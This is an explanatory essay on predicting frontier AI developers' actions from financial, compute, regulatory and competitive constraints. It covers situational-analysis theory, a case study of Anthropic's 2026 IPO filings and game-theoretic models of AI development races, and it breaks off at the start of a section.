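# Predicting what frontier AI developers will do from competitive, trade and regulatory constraints

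## What it means to predict a developer from its constraints

Forecasting from constraints means predicting what an organisation will do by working out what it can do, and what it would have to give up to do it, before asking what it wants. Political analysts and investors use this approach on governments, and forecasters can also apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies make many public promises while competing for customers, money and chips under laws that differ between countries.

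Suppose one of them has promised to hold back its next model until outside testers finish examining it, which will take four months. A rival has just released something comparable. Two forecasters have to say whether the model will be on sale within three months. The first reads the promise closely, looks at who signed it and how firm the wording is, and answers 15 percent. The second starts with the company's position: how many months of cash it has, how easily its customers could move to the rival, whether any law punishes an early release. She answers 65 percent. (The case and both figures are illustrative.)

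A developer's promise is evidence of what it will do, because a company that breaks one usually loses some trust. But how much trust it loses, and whether it can withstand the loss, depends on its position. A forecaster who starts from the company's constraints can therefore weigh that loss alongside its other constraints. A forecaster who starts from the wording of the promise has no similar way to account for the company's cash balance.

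A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among their closest Chinese competitors. The states that matter most are the United States and China, where these companies are based. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips. Taiwan matters because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Netherlands because ASML, which is based there, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea because of its memory chips. The European Union also matters because it makes laws for a market that few developers would want to lose.

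### The basic terms

A stated intention is what an actor says it will do, in any form from an interview to a securities filing. A preference is what the actor wants, whether or not it says so. The two can easily differ. For example, a chief executive may announce a plan she dislikes because investors expect it, or say nothing about one she favors.

A constraint is a limit on what an actor can do, or can do without losses it could not bear, regardless of what it wants. A company cannot train on chips that do not exist, however determined it is. Whether it could bear the loss of a market is less clear-cut, and most of the serious objections to the method concern how to judge what losses an actor can bear.

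At any given moment, most constraints don't affect what a developer does. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips and its next training run needs 70,000 (illustrative figures again). Its slack, the difference between what an actor uses and what a constraint allows, is 30,000 chips. If a government order takes away 20,000 chips, the run will still go ahead as planned. If the order takes away 40,000, the developer has to use all 60,000 that remain and shrink or delay the run. The chip supply is then a binding constraint, one whose loosening would change what the actor does. When several limits look tight at once, it can be hard to tell which one binds, and a forecaster who picks the wrong one will follow news that doesn't affect the developer's actions.

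The last term is the exit option, the possibility of leaving a market, jurisdiction, contract, treaty or race. A developer that dislikes a European rule can obey it, lobby against it, or withhold the product from Europe. The exit option matters even if the developer never uses it, because a regulator who takes the possibility seriously may offer easier terms.

### Leaving motives out

The idea that knowing an agent's situation can replace knowing its psychology is fairly old. *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality* (Langlois, 1998) traces it from the sociologist Max Weber to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that an observer who knows an agent's situation well often needs to know very little about the agent's mind. Popper called this situational analysis and thought it was the method economists already used.

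Armen Alchian was the first of two economists who then showed, by different routes, how little the analysis needs to assume about what people think. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) describes thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling in a few days, without knowing why any of them chose their road. If someone moves the stations to another road, the pattern of traffic shifts even though no traveller has changed his mind.

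In a market, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if that profit is not the largest possible and the firm was not aiming for it. A firm that loses money disappears, whatever it believed it was doing.

One of Alchian's examples shows that companies' truthful accounts of their own behaviour can be a poor guide to what their industry will do. Wages rise, a researcher surveys businessmen, and every one replies that he does not adjust his workforce when wages go up. Even if they are all telling the truth, the industry's average use of labour falls, because the firms that happened to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest and more of them survive.

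This is a powerful result, but a narrower one than it looks. Alchian is explicit that he is predicting the make-up of the surviving group, and that no single firm in it need have changed at all. Applied to AI, the argument supports a sentence such as "if early release pays, the leading developers in some years' time will be ones that release early". It gives no support to "this developer will release in March". The filter also needs plenty of varied travellers, and it needs them to run out of fuel. Half a dozen developers are not thousands, and one with a very large tank can go a long way down the wrong road. (How quickly rivals punish a slow developer is what models of technology races try to work out.)

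In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker argued that irrational shoppers, even those who choose at random, still buy less of a good when its price rises, because a fixed budget then buys less. His argument does not depend on anyone failing.

Suppose a shopper has 100 to spend on two goods and is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line, the set of combinations that use up the money. If the first good costs 1, she may buy any amount of it from 0 to 100, and the average across many such shoppers is 50. If the price doubles to 2, the possible amounts run from 0 to 50 and the average falls to 25. In general, with a budget M and a price p, the average purchase is M/(2p), so average purchases fall as the price rises even though no shopper is maximising anything.

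The same example shows where the prediction fails. A shopper who chooses at random both before and after the price rise has a one in four chance of buying more after it, so the forecast is safe for the average but not for an individual. A much tighter limit would make the individual predictable. At a price of 50 she can buy between 0 and 2 units, so a forecaster who guesses 1 cannot be wrong by more than 1, whatever her tastes.

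Becker needed a different argument for producers. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a post on the blog *Three-Toed Sloth*, reconstructs it: producers cannot run losses for ever, so a falling price drives some of them out and a rising one lets more of them stay. This explanation, too, does not depend on what they want. The post concludes that the explanation lies in institutions (budgets that people cannot exceed, losses that firms cannot sustain) and that different institutions would give different economics. Becker would have disliked this conclusion, but it seems right, and it matters here because a company whose investors will cover its losses for years operates under a different institution from a corner shop.

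Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not got rid of rationality after all, because he assumed that consumers were price takers, people who accept the going price as a fact. A shopper buying onions is a price taker, but a developer that orders a large share of a chipmaker's output can move its own budget line by negotiating, contracting for years of supply in advance or paying for the design of its own chip.

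### One exit or several

*Situational Determinism in Economics* (1972), by the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis, distinguishes single-exit from multiple-exit situations. A forecaster can use this distinction to judge when constraints are enough to predict what an agent will do. An "exit" here is a course of action, not a departure from a market. In a single-exit situation the constraints leave only one viable action, so an observer can predict it without knowing the agent's preferences. The standard example is a small seller in a perfectly competitive market. The market sets the price and technology sets the costs, so the seller either produces the quantity they imply or goes out of business. In a multiple-exit situation, such as a market with a few large sellers who each watch the others, several actions are defensible, and a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do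 and how it makes decisions.

Later writers have criticized parts of this. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, accepts that Latsis's defence of his alternative clashed with the philosophy of science he claimed to be applying, but still finds the distinction useful for exposing how badly economists want fully deterministic models. Neves (2004), in *Situational analysis beyond 'single-exit' modelling*, goes further and faults single-exit models for neglecting how the world works, but keeps situational analysis itself. These criticisms apply to a forecaster who assumes that a situation is single-exit, but not to one who checks case by case.

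The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that explanations treating people as rational choosers work best where the environment constrains them most. They therefore work better for firms in competitive markets than for consumers, who face little penalty for odd tastes. On this view, economists succeed in explaining firms because the market has removed managers who didn't act as the theory predicts, or left them no room to act differently, and this success is no sign that managers are unusually logical.

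Exits are easy to miscount. Langlois borrows an example from Michael Jensen and William Meckling, the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit that the United States imposed in the 1970s. On paper, drivers could slow down or travel some other way. Many instead bought citizens' band radios and radar detectors and kept speeding, because their time was worth more to them than the petrol the law was meant to save. The lawmakers had not planned for this response. A developer short of chips may likewise rent them in another country or find a way to train with fewer, and a forecaster who listed only "wait" and "scale down" would miss both options.

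### Papic's version for politics

The best-known recent attempt to forecast from constraints comes from finance. *Geopolitical Alpha* (Papic, 2021) opens with a phone call in 2010, when the strategist Marko Papic was starting out as the Europe analyst at Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm in Texas. The president of Germany had resigned in the middle of the euro crisis, and a hedge fund was preparing to sell everything. Papic admitted to the client that he did not know who the president was, and said this was why the news did not matter. The office is ceremonial, so its holder could not have changed German policy whatever he thought about bailing out Greece.

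Papic argues that a policymaker can drop a preference, and must when a constraint blocks it, but that constraints are "neither optional nor subject to preferences". Analysts should therefore study the constraints on a policymaker rather than the policymaker. He calls this approach a framework, less deterministic than a theory and less prescriptive than a method, and admits that it is messy.

Papic also ranks the constraints. According to a review of the book (Blasco, 2021), political constraints come first (the government's majority, its popularity, and the median voter's opinion), followed by economic and financial ones such as debt, deficits and inflation, and then geopolitical ones, which start from a country's location. Constitutional and legal limits come last, and an analyst considers them only if the others don't settle the question, because politicians are good at getting around the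 law. Papic calls legal limits "constraint–preference hybrids" in a chapter heading.

Papic's model case is Greece in 2015, which he discusses in an interview, CFA Institute's *Marko Papic* (2020). The new Greek government liked brinkmanship and may have wanted to leave the euro, but the median voter did not want to leave. Papic argues that voters' preference determined the outcome, and that investors who followed the ministers' speeches overestimated the risk of an exit.

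The ranking does not apply unchanged to companies, which have no median voter. The closest equivalent is whoever can stop paying or remove the management, which means investors, large customers and sometimes the staff, whose skills are scarce. Law should probably rank higher for a company than for a government, since a government with a majority can rewrite a statute, while a company can only lobby for a change, break the law, or leave. The one exception Papic admits applies fairly well to companies. Blasco reports his concession that a whole society may become "hysterical" and push its politicians to ignore material limits, and that nobody can forecast how long this will last. Investors in a boom can similarly let a company ignore its losses for as long as they keep funding it.

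### Gallo's objection

*How to Forecast Policy Decisions*, by the political risk analyst Carlo Gallo, challenges the basis of the rule by arguing that what counts as a constraint depends on the goal. A busy road constrains someone walking to a grocer's on the far side, but not the same person walking to a chemist's on the near side. An analyst who claims to have left preferences out has therefore assumed one without saying so, usually that leaders want to avoid damaging their countries' economies.

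Gallo's second point is that leaders act on the limits they believe they face, a belief shaped by patchy information and their own ideology. He illustrates both points with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He says most analysts thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing, because sanctions and the strain on the army would make an invasion ruinous. Gallo argues that Putin put his personal hold on power above the national economy, and probably also misjudged Ukrainian resistance.

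Papic was among those who did not expect Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak and Paul Swartz, in a 2024 book excerpted in Chief Executive as *(Dis)Trusting Geopolitical Experts and Models*, point out that *Geopolitical Alpha* had dismissed the idea of Putin rebuilding the Russian empire by force, arguing that Russia depended too heavily on selling gas to Europe. One wrong forecast does not refute Papic's framework, which he never called infallible. Russia did depend on those sales, and the cost of losing them was real, but Papic wrongly assumed that Putin could not bear it, which was a judgement about Putin himself.

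Papic had already conceded part of Gallo's objection. In the CFA Institute interview, he agrees that ideology and preferences matter but defends ignoring them because they are hard to use, an analyst has limited time, and material constraints are the best predictor most of the time. This only partly answers Gallo, because Papic does not say when constraints are not the best predictor.

Gallo's own article contains a better reply. Where leaders must win competitive elections, he writes, their wish to keep power pushes them towards policies that suit most citizens, so an analyst who wrongly credits them with public spirit will usually get the forecast right anyway. The same should hold for a company that has to keep its customers and raise new money every year. A forecaster must still assume that the company wants to stay in business at the frontier, but this is a weak assumption, because nearly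 every goal its leaders might have, from profit to safety research, requires staying there. Gallo is right that a forecast needs some assumptions about preferences, but it needs very few when the constraints are tight enough.

The reply weakens as the decision-maker becomes more insulated. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so shareholders cannot remove him the way voters can remove a prime minister. The reply is also weaker over short periods, which matters because forecasting questions about AI developers nearly always specify a date. Gallo separates a theory of politics, which explains why reckless leaders eventually face the consequences, from a theory of policymaking, which has to predict what they will do next. Alchian's and Becker's results about firms belong mostly to the first kind, since firms take time to run out of money.

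Constraints predict an action only when few viable actions remain, and a forecaster has to check this each time. If the company that promised to wait for its testers has six weeks of cash and is losing customers, it will release the model or close, and whether it meant its promise hardly matters. If it has three years of cash, it can release now, wait the full four months, give access to a few chosen customers, or sell an older model more cheaply, and it will survive any of these. In that case, the forecaster who read the promise knows something useful that the other forecaster does not. The frontier developers are few and large, and several have a lot of money or can easily raise it, which may put them closer to the second case than the first.

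## Finding the constraint that binds

A forecaster begins by naming one decision and a date, such as whether a company will put its new model on sale before 1 March. Each possible choice uses up time, money or chips, which the company either has or doesn't have. Whether the company will behave responsibly is much harder to forecast, because nobody can list what each answer would require.

Next she lists the actions open to the company, including ones it hasn't mentioned, and notes what could stop each one. The usual constraints are money, computing power (compute), electricity, staff, existing contracts, the law, and the likely response of rivals. The hard part is finding the one or two constraints that bind.

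### What one more unit is worth

Economists measure how tight a limit is by its shadow price, which is how much better an actor would do with one more unit of the limited resource. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and 40 units of evaluation staff, who test models before they go on sale, and that each release needs 20 units of compute and 10 of staff. The compute is enough for 100/20 = 5 releases, but the staff can handle only 40/10 = 4. The developer makes four releases, and 20 units of compute go unused.

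One more unit of staff would let the developer make another tenth of a release, if it plans over a long enough period for fractions to count. Adding a unit of compute would not allow any more releases, because 20 units are already idle. The shadow price of staff is therefore 0.1 releases, and the shadow price of compute is zero, as it is for any resource with slack. We forecast that the firm will move people into evaluation before it buys chips, and we would not expect more releases on news of a large chip order.

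This holds only near the developer's current position. Once it has 50 units of staff, both limits allow five releases, and more staff won't allow more releases without more chips.

A new technique can also change which constraints bind. Suppose engineers automate part of the testing, so that a release can use 25 units of compute and only 8 of staff. If every release used this method, compute would run out after four. But about 2.2 releases by the old method and 2.2 by the new one would use up both resources and give about 4.4 in total. Compute now has a positive shadow price, even though the developer's chip supply has not shrunk. A forecaster who had done only the first calculation would overlook chip orders, which now matter.

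If a release is worth $50 million, this developer should be willing to pay up to $5 million for a unit of staff. This is useful because outsiders can't see a shadow price, but they can often see what a company pays.

### Four tests from growth diagnostics

In practice the forecaster doesn't have numbers like the 20 and the 10. Development economists have a similar problem with poor countries, which may lack credit, roads, schools and reliable courts all at once. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed looking for the shortage that, if eased, would raise growth the most. They compared Brazil with El Salvador. Brazilian firms wanted to borrow even at very high interest rates, which suggested that finance was holding back investment. In El Salvador credit was cheap and investment was still low, so more credit would probably have changed little.

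Hausmann, Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner later developed this into four tests, in a 2008 guide they called a "Mindbook". The first test is whether the suspected constraint has a high shadow price. A developer short of compute will pay extra for chips it can use this month, or will ration customers' access. One short of cash will borrow at high rates or sell shares cheaply. The premium for speed is a better sign than the price itself, because good chips are expensive for everyone.

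They also check whether results change when a constraint is eased. If a new data centre opens and the developer relaxes its usage limits and sells more, compute was probably the binding constraint. If sales stay flat, the binding constraint was probably something else.

Attempts to get around a limit are further evidence that it binds. Factories buy generators where the grid is unreliable. A developer short of compute might rent it from a competitor, and one that finds a law restrictive might move a service abroad.

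The last test is whether actors that need little of the scarce thing do better than those that need a lot. The Mindbook's example is the Sahara, which has many camels and few hippos because water is scarce there. If compute is the binding constraint, developers whose models are small and need little compute should be gaining on developers with very large ones. This is the weakest of the tests for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they differ in many other ways.

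### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives outsiders an unusually good chance to try these tests. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The decision to forecast is whether Anthropic will keep adding compute over the following twelve months or slow down. It could sign more contracts, let some lapse, ration customers' access, or take capacity away from research. The main candidates for the binding constraint are cash, compute and its position against rivals.

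Staff are easier to rule out. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, to roughly 5,300, while revenue over the trailing twelve months grew by about 1,200 percent. A shortage of people clearly did not stop sales from growing. (It could still delay a release, because the published totals don't separate out the people who test models.)

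Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Over the same two quarters, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts the cash at $95.6 billion and the short-term investments at $36.3 billion. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it still had most of what investors had given it. The newsletter thezvi made the same point from the June figures.

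### Why the commitment totals differ

This money can be compared with Anthropic's promises to buy compute. News reports published within about five weeks of each other put the total of those promises between $450 billion and $895 billion. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus and reported at least $518 billion in deals with six partners (published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the deals named in the October filing and gets $782–807 billion. Comparing the two lists of deals explains the whole difference between these two totals.

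| Partner | September draft ($bn) | October filing ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| SpaceXAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| AMD | over 20 | over 20 |
| Further Google-designed chips, several suppliers | not counted | 125–150 (estimate) |
| Nscale | not counted | up to 44.6 |
| Lambda | not counted | about 41.3 |
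| **Sum** | **about 518** | **about 782–807** |

About $53 billion of the increase comes from larger deals with SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google. The rest comes from three line items that the September total left out. Both totals also combine different kinds of commitments. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum regardless of use, while the SpaceXAI figure is the maximum it would pay under a contract it can cancel. The four partners whose deals are hardest to exit (Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft) account for $413.7 billion of the September total, matching the roughly 80 percent that Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

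Anthropic left its own total blank in October. In the November amendment, it gave a total of $895.4 billion for all its purchase commitments and leases, including contracts signed after 30 September.

Whether Anthropic can pay its bills next year depends on when the payments fall due, which these totals don't show. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

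### Is cash the limit?

The best way to check is with a pessimistic calculation. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stops growing and stays at $17.0 billion a quarter, or about $68 billion a year. Third-quarter operating costs were $17.5 billion. Compute made up about $9.9 billion of that (the nine-month figure of $18.8 billion less $8.9 billion for the first half), and $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Everything else cost about $5.7 billion a quarter, or $23 billion a year. That leaves $45 billion a year for compute.

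In the first year the gap is 69.8 − 45, or about $25 billion, which reduces the company's $132 billion to $107 billion. From October 2027 to the end of 2030 the commitments average (447.5 − 69.8)/3.25, or about $116 billion a year, and the gap grows to $71 billion a year. At that rate the money runs out in the spring of 2029.

This rough estimate spreads payments evenly and leaves out interest and new contracts. It may also leave out some of the rent to SpaceXAI, because the contract becomes cancelable in early 2027. Even if the $69.8 billion included none of that rent, the first-year gap would be about $62 billion, less than half of what Anthropic had in hand.

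The price investors paid for new Anthropic shares supports the same conclusion. In November they bought 956 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, and planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately. If it raised both amounts and its revenue did not grow, its money would last until about autumn 2030.

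So cash was not a binding constraint on any decision due within a year. It could become one around the end of the decade if revenue is lower than expected. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to justify the commitments already made.

### Is compute the limit?

Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A company selling shares has a reason to say that demand exceeds what it can supply, so the claim needs checking against Anthropic's actions.

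The best evidence that compute was Anthropic's binding constraint is the price it paid for more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's statement that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic had also been rationing customers. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) described paying users hitting usage limits and outages in April, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that frequent downtime was driving some business clients to competitors.

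To ease the shortage, Anthropic turned in May to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for data centre capacity, even though Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" (Fortune, 2026). The arrangement has since grown. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. From early 2027 either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so a direct competitor will be able to withdraw all of this capacity.

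The financing of new chips is weaker evidence, but it also suggests that hardware is a tighter constraint than money. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a fund of $34.5 billion in debt, led by the investment firm Apollo, that pays for racks of Google-designed chips for Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the pace of spending depends on deliveries. Lenders would want this arrangement even if chips were plentiful, because it keeps the debt in line with the equipment they could seize.

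Anthropic's revenue did rise as its compute grew, but the gain per extra dollar of compute shrank. Tom's Hardware reports that the company earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies that it spent about $5.6 billion on compute that quarter and $3.4 billion in the first. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $3.10 of extra revenue between the first and second quarters, but only about $1.25 between the second and third. Part of the drop reflects the higher price of short-term capacity, and much of the compute goes into research that can't earn anything until later. But a forecaster would also expect a drop like this if compute were starting to become a less binding constraint.

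### Or is it the competition?

A developer is short of compute if customers are queuing for its service, and short of customers if its servers are idle. The same service can't have both problems at once, so signs of weak demand count against compute being the binding constraint.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Price reductions and contract discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have prompted them. thezvi attributes the slower quarter mainly to Anthropic's models, which he thinks compared less well with OpenAI's for a few months. If he is right, more chips would not have helped much.

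About 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or cancel with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which are also its investors, suppliers and rivals.

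Even so, a company with spare servers would not normally pay a premium for $5.0 billion of extra ones. Most likely, compute was still the binding constraint in the autumn of 2026, though less tightly than in the spring, and competition kept Anthropic from letting its customers wait. The forecast is that Anthropic will keep adding compute through 2027, even at poor prices. That forecast would be wrong if Anthropic gave up the SpaceXAI capacity without replacing it.

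Which constraint binds can depend on the decision being predicted. Whether Anthropic will cut its prices by March, for example, would depend far more on its position against rivals than on its supply of chips. The time allowed also matters. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so having cash helps little with a shortage this month but a lot with one in 2028.

### OpenAI's plans and its cash

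OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It filed confidentially for a listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the listing would not happen in 2026. Outsiders have to rely on announcements and leaks, and the figures vary widely. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash through 2029.

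Altman's figure works out at $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion in annualised revenue he expected OpenAI to pass by the end of 2025. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, roughly 1.6 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because its figures are a year older and the industry grows very fast. It still suggests that OpenAI's plans depended much more than Anthropic's on money not yet raised.

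OpenAI's supply of compute looked better. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, and OpenAI's coding tool offered more usage for the money. If both impressions are right, a fall in investors' enthusiasm would change OpenAI's behaviour sooner than Anthropic's, while a delay in chip deliveries would change Anthropic's sooner. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion is consistent with this, although the two figures cover different periods, and a company can revise a target much more easily than a lease.

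### How the diagnosis goes wrong

Forecasters can easily mistake a visible limit for a binding one. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was a change in the recorded value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because investors valued Anthropic more highly. That part of the loss used no cash, so it gave no reason to expect cuts. The $895 billion of commitments is also easy to misread, because about half of it falls due after 2030.

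The other danger is that the limit changes before the company decides. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56–63 billion before fees. A day later, the company sold enough shares to raise about $79 billion. It could easily have raised less than planned, because the Nasdaq, where it listed, had fallen by more than 11 percent since early October.

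A company's own rules can also change which constraint binds. Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Meeting that definition would bring extra safety requirements. If those include more testing before each release, testers could become the scarce resource, and some of Anthropic's expensive compute would go unused until they finished.

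## Reading competitive pressure

A developer whose testers have fallen behind can delay its model's release until they finish. How much it would lose by waiting depends largely on its rivals. Their behavior is harder to predict than the developer's finances are to assess, because each rival acts on what it expects the others to do. Economists study this problem with models of races, in which a developer may go faster than it would like because it expects the others to go fast.

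### Why a developer hurries

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of competition among AI developers. Each developer decides once how much care to take. More care slows development, and finishing first is worth so much that developers may sacrifice safety for speed.

A small example with illustrative figures shows how this can happen even if everyone understands the danger. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins 80 percent of the time. A careful winner's model is safe, but a hasty winner's model has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize.

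If both are careful, each can expect 50. A developer that is hasty while its rival is careful can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. A careful developer can expect only 20 against a hasty rival, while a hasty one can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer can expect more by being hasty whatever its rival does, so both are hasty and expect 40 each, less than the 50 each could expect if both were careful.

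Now suppose haste carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. Against a careful rival, haste brings 40 and care brings 50. Against a hasty rival, haste brings 25 and care brings 20. Each developer now does best by copying the other, so if both are careful or both are hasty, neither has a reason to switch. If the chance of disaster is above 60 percent, care is better whatever the rival does.

When the chance of disaster is below 37.5 percent or above 60 percent, there is only one possible outcome, and a forecaster needs to know only how dangerous the developers think rushing is. Between those figures, the forecaster also needs to know what each developer expects the other to do.

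### What a month of delay costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a recent working paper, models this kind of race quantitatively. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

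At a research share of 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months. Halving the share less than doubles the time, for two reasons. In the model, research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Each developer's compute also doubles every six months, so a slower developer does its later work with more compute.

Together, these assumptions make the research effort in month t proportional to √x × 2^(t/12), where x is the research share in percent. By month T, the effort adds up to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1), leaving out a constant. The total needed to finish is the same at any share, so:

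√x × (2^(T/12) − 1) = √50 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For a share of 25 percent, this gives 2^(T/12) = 1 + √2 × 1.83 = 3.59, and T is 22.1 months, so a developer that halves its research arrives only about four months later.

Delay can make the period safer because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any one of the three developers would destroy what all three have, so they share the benefit equally when one slows down. The developer that slows down bears all the losses from its delay but gets only a third of the benefit.

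The delay also makes the developer less likely to win a contest for commercial leadership. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a given rival by about 2.5. The winner's prize is half of the total value at stake, and the developers keep the other half whoever wins.

Gan's figures imply that if only one of the three developers halves its research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 72 percent, that developer's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 27 percent, and its expected payoff falls by about 1 percent. If all three halve their research, the risk falls to 66 percent, each developer's chance of winning stays the same, and each one's expected payoff rises by about 35 percent.

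Gan expresses the general result as a hurdle, which is how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a developer accepts it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, which binds every competing developer, a developer loses only 0.25 percent from a month of delay, because profits arrive later. A racing developer loses that 0.25 percent plus another 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning. Because the racing developer gets only a third of the benefit, the month must lower the hazard by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent, before waiting is worthwhile.

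The hurdle for a month's delay is r under a common rule and Nr + κ(N − 1)π in a race, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the contest, and π is the prize's share of the total value. If a month's delay lowered the hazard by 5 percent, the three developers as a group would gain 20 times what they lost by waiting, but none of them would accept the delay alone.

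| Situation in Gan's model | Research share (%) | Length of period (months) | Risk of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving first | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Two racing developers | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Four or five racing developers | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

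The common rule lengthens the period from 18 to 69 months by almost stopping capability research while safety research continues. This pace maximises the developers' joint payoff, which excludes anything customers or the public might gain or lose.

### How far to trust the 18 and the 69

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend exactly 50 percent of their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be, given its other assumptions, to make developers take a 75 percent risk, but not whether competition is that strong.

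If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, developers won't settle at 50 percent however much a head start is worth. If the contest keeps its original strength, they race harder, at 95 percent. The model's results also depend on safety research paying off over time. Otherwise, delay only lengthens everyone's exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

The calibration also fails when the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because developers would then pass the 50 percent share even if arriving first earned them nothing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates run from 5 to 10 percent, though these don't assume a rush, which should increase the risk. A developer whose leaders believe the risk is that low may rush even without a reward for arriving first, so a forecaster who expected it to slow down when a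 rival had a setback would probably be wrong.

### When one developer holds back

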